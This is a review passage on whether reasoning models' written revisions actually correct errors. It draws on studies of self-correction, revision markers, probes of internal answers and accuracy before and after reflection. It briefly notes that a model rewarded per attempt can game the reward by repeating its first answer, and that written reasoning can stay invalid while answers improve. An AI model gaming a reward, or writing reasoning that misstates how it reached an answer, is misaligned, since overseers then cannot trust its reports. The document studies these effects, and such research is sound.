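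Tang and colleagues provide evidence that their model inherited its strategies from pretraining. The trained model sometimes wrote phrases such as "brain fart" when it doubted a step, and they suspect it picked these up from internet forums. Early in training, the model's pass@1024 increased, which they attribute to reward unlocking dormant patterns from pretraining. It then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't go beyond the knowledge and patterns in the pretrained model. This is hard to reconcile with their description of these strategies as discovered from scratch.

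A single trace is not enough to show that a model has learned to correct itself. The paper on DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO, included an example of a model that had apparently learned to write "wait a moment" and reconsider. When Kou and colleagues sampled the released model, it wrote "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens, and so did its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The published passage may well have been a real revision, but it was not typical of the model's output.

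## Whether written revisions correct anything

Counting a model's written revisions doesn't show whether they fix mistakes, so researchers have compared answers before and after revision, planted errors in solutions, and checked whether a model's favoured answer changes when it writes that it is reconsidering.

### Asking a model to check its answer

In 2023, language models usually became less accurate when researchers asked them to review their own reasoning. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-4 had initially answered 191 problems correctly and nine incorrectly, so the first review could raise its accuracy only if it corrected wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones.

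GPT-3.5 had more room to improve, but it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a single review cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options were often plausible, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards another option. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt told it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

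*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a model on examples of wrong answers followed by corrections made it much better at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but worse at correcting its own. Kim and colleagues summarise two reasons for such failures. A fine-tuned model may learn to correct the original model's mistakes but then make different ones itself. It may also learn to give a strong first answer and hardly revise it.

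Plain reward training can fail in the second way too. If a model earns a point for each of two attempts, it can get full marks by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The 2024 paper's own method, SCoRe, therefore trained the second attempt first, while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's so that there were still mistakes to correct. It then rewarded both attempts and added a bonus to the second:

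$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer earns the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one brings an equal penalty, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

On MATH problems, a model trained with SCoRe scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempts than on its first. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and changed 1.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 15.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers alone. This is direct evidence that reward can produce self-correction in a language model, but the developers had to reward improvement specifically, and the prompt asked for the second attempt.

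Most reasoning models since then have revised their work within a single trace, and their developers have usually rewarded only the final answer. A correct answer therefore receives the same reward whether the model gets it right at once or reaches it by correcting itself.

### Does "wait" follow mistakes?

If reward training added only the appearance of correction, revision markers such as "wait" would become more common after both correct and incorrect steps. Kou and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3 7B, which had learned to write "wait" in mid-training and used it more after zero-RL. For each problem, they prepared the opening of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences.

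The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty openings after which the model writes the marker. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the same share for correct openings. A high hit rate means little by itself, since a model that wrote "wait" after everything would score 100%. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into separate measures of sensitivity and readiness:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

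The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is 0 if the word is equally common after faulty and correct steps, and it grows as the word becomes more common after faulty steps than after correct ones. The criterion, $c$, falls as the model uses the word more readily.

| OLMo-3 7B, "wait" only | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
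|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 47.1% | 19.9% | −0.07 | −0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After reward training | 73.7% | 25.4% | 0.63 | −0.66 | 1.29 | 0.01 |

(Kou and colleagues calculated $d'$ and $c$ from unrounded rates.)

The model wrote "wait" more readily after training, but that doesn't account for the whole change. If $d'$ had stayed at 0.77 while the criterion fell to 0.01, the word would have followed about 65% of faulty openings and 35% of correct ones. It actually followed more of the faulty openings and fewer of the correct ones, so it had become a better sign of an error. Kou and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that the word would lose its connection with errors.

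This is good evidence that reward training made the model's revision markers more responsive to mistakes. But it comes from one training run, and the researchers tested only arithmetic errors that they had planted. The test stops after two sentences, so it doesn't show whether the model fixed anything afterward. In two related models that developers had fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, sensitivity changed little. For all revision markers together, $d'$ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

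In ordinary use, "wait" would often be a false alarm even after training. If 5% of a model's steps contained an error, these rates imply that about 11% of its uses of "wait" would follow an error before training and 13% afterwards.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues, who found that over 90% of reflections only confirm an answer, also measured how much reflection adds to accuracy by comparing the first candidate answer in each trace with the final one. They used 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

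After reinforcement learning, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter one, but the accuracy added by later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so the result shows that, on this measure, reward added almost no correction to models that could already write reflections.

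However, the measure misses revisions made before the first candidate answer. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, wrote an average of about 9,200 tokens per 2024 AIME problem before that point. If it corrected a mistake or abandoned a failing approach in those tokens, the method counts the result as part of the first try. Some of the 7.7 points could therefore come from better revision before the first answer.

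Kang and colleagues also tried to teach correction by example, fine-tuning two models on traces for the same 6,000 problems. They varied the share of traces in which a right answer followed a wrong one, from 0% to 100%. The share made no clear difference to how often the models corrected themselves. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time for Llama and 3.6% to 4.6% of the time for Qwen. As in the 2024 work, training on successful corrections didn't teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

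Reflection still improved accuracy somewhat. Stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a candidate answer cut token use by 30%, but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The detector sometimes stopped the model too soon, which probably added to the loss. Even so, the 3.8-point drop is close to the 3.5 points the model gained between its first and final answers in the main comparison.

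### Traces that change strategy

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more negative result. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They collected more than a million reasoning traces during training, and GPT-4o labeled 6.31% of them as containing a shift from one strategy to another. In the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of traces without one.

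Much of that gap comes from combining the three tasks. About 83% of the smallest model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Controlling for the problem shrank the difference to about 8 points, but traces with shifts were still less accurate.

A gap like this can appear even if no revision does harm, because a model is more likely to change strategy when its first one is failing. Suppose 80 of 100 traces are correct and the other 20 contain a mistake. The model revises 10 of the faulty traces and corrects four. Only 40% of the revised traces end correctly, compared with 89% of the rest, yet revision has raised the number of correct answers from 80 to 84.

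The researchers also found no sign that shifts became helpful later in training. But their training had a small effect overall, raising the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so it is a weak test of what a long run like R1-Zero's might do. DeepSeek-R1 also scored surprisingly low in their tests, solving only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems, while Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for the updated version. A tight token limit or strict answer matching might explain the low score, and a token limit would also cut off long revisions.

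In a separate experiment, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro prompted the smallest model to reconsider every answer. Its mathematics accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers (50,574) and changed almost the same share of its right answers to wrong ones (23,500). Accuracy rose only because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Behaviours that go with right answers

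Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared "thinking" models, which developers train to write long reasoning traces, with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. For each behaviour they calculated its lift:

$$\text{Lift} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{absent})$$

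Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for other models. They also expressed uncertainty and tested hypotheses much more often. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was more closely tied to right answers than these behaviours were, but it was about equally common in both kinds of model. Self-correction had a lift of 12.4 points on text problems and expressing uncertainty had a lift of −13.9, while matched confidence had a lift of 79.6.

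The last figure is probably too high. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a model's confidence as justified when the model's answer was right. Responses with that label were right 99.6% of the time.

Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 250 MATH problems and compared traces on the same problem to control for difficulty. Traces with self-correction were more accurate than those without it, by 27 points in the thinking version and 8 points in the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that the thinking version's revisions were more useful as well as more frequent.

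This is also the opposite of what d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found when they compared traces on the same problem. Qwen3-4B is a stronger model than the one they studied most. The labels also differ, since Nyandwi and colleagues count correcting a single step as self-correction, while d'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted only changes of strategy. Correcting one step may be more likely to succeed than changing strategy in the middle of a failing solution.

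Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. But much of this association follows from how the comparison is set up, because a trace that goes wrong and still ends correctly will usually contain a correction.

None of this isolates the effect of reward. Nyandwi and colleagues also examined two versions of OLMo-3 that developers had fine-tuned but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned for thinking corrected itself in 34.5% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning on examples alone can therefore produce a difference as large as the one between the finished models.

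### Does the favoured answer change too?

A written revision is better evidence of correction if the answer inside the network changes too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1's activations to predict which multiple-choice option the model would finally pick. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the trace, long before the model wrote it. On graduate-level science questions, their accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned.

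In 215 of 522 general-knowledge traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. About one step in 50 in these traces was a reconsideration, a sudden realisation or a backtrack, compared with about one in 22 in the other traces. This roughly twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but it does show that the model wrote more revisions when its answer was less settled.

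One trace shows a real revision. The question is what a line of code written in Python 2 syntax prints in Python 3. The probe first predicts the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90%. At step 38 the model writes about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switch to another option.

The researchers couldn't find a consistent order between shifts in the probe's prediction and written revisions. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as it did at other times. This pattern disappeared on the science questions, and in another model, GPT-OSS, the written revision tended to come first. The probe predicts the model's final choice, right or wrong, so a shift is evidence that the model changed its answer but not that it corrected a mistake.

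Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, offer more indirect evidence. They compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary instruction-tuned models on logic puzzles and Countdown. The distilled models got stuck repeating the same line of reasoning much less often than the instruction-tuned models. They also gave lower probabilities to sentences such as "Is that possible?" than to sentences restating the puzzle, and on Countdown their average uncertainty rose with difficulty. This fits the idea that reflective sentences appear where a model is unsure, but Yang and colleagues didn't count corrections, and their distilled models had learned by imitation.

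Their claim about the models' internal layers is weaker. They report that distilled models separate easy puzzles from hard ones in early layers but less clearly in later ones. They measure this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap. All the scores they quote lie between −0.045 and 0.011, so the models barely separated the puzzles in any layer.

Reward can also raise accuracy while the written reasoning stays wrong. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating such text as a record of thinking, describes models trained on irrelevant traces. GRPO improved their solutions, but their traces remained mostly invalid. A revision in such a trace could hardly explain the right answer.

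### Easy problems and hard ones

The net-gain formula helps explain how revisions can correct errors and still add little to accuracy. The table averages Kang and colleagues' results over their eight models. Its last column divides the net gain by the share of first answers that were wrong. This gives a minimum for the fix rate, because broken answers reduce the net gain.

| Mathematics test | First answer right | Final answer right | Net gain (points) | Gain as a share of wrong first answers |
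|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |
| AMC | 88.4% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 5.9 | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |

On MATH-500, the easiest test, the models made few mistakes but recovered from at least four in ten of them. On the two AIME tests they made many more mistakes and, on balance, fixed few of them. A model can find a slip in an easy problem by checking its work, but more checking often won't fix a wrong answer to a hard problem, because the model lacks the knowledge or skill to solve it. This matches the condition that further computation must be able to reveal the mistake.

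Part of the pattern may be an artefact of answer extraction. Human checkers judged about 6% of the extracted candidate answers to be faulty, and only 9% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so some apparent corrections could be misread first answers. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easier to extract than the fractions and expressions in MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench. This difference could explain why Olympiad Bench shows such a large gain even though it is a hard test.

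Models also reflect more on easier problems. They wrote more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on AIME, so much of the extra text went to problems they had already solved. This is why most reflections confirm an answer even when a fair share of first mistakes get fixed. Similarly, Nyandwi and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of responses to visual mathematics problems but gained only 5.9 points from doing so, compared with 30.0 for a 2-billion-parameter one.

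Correction can also improve modestly while reflection's contribution to accuracy stays flat, because reward training leaves fewer wrong first answers to fix. For example, if first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 67.7% and the net gain from later reflection rises from 3.0 points to 3.1, that gain grows from 7.5% of the wrong first answers to 9.6%.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares backtracking in 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The total amount hardly changed, but backtracking increased in correct attempts and decreased in incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that training moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. A simpler explanation may be that the trained model solved some harder problems that had always required a lot of backtracking. Attempts at those problems would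 then move from the incorrect group to the correct one, which could shift the averages in this way without any change in how the model revised.
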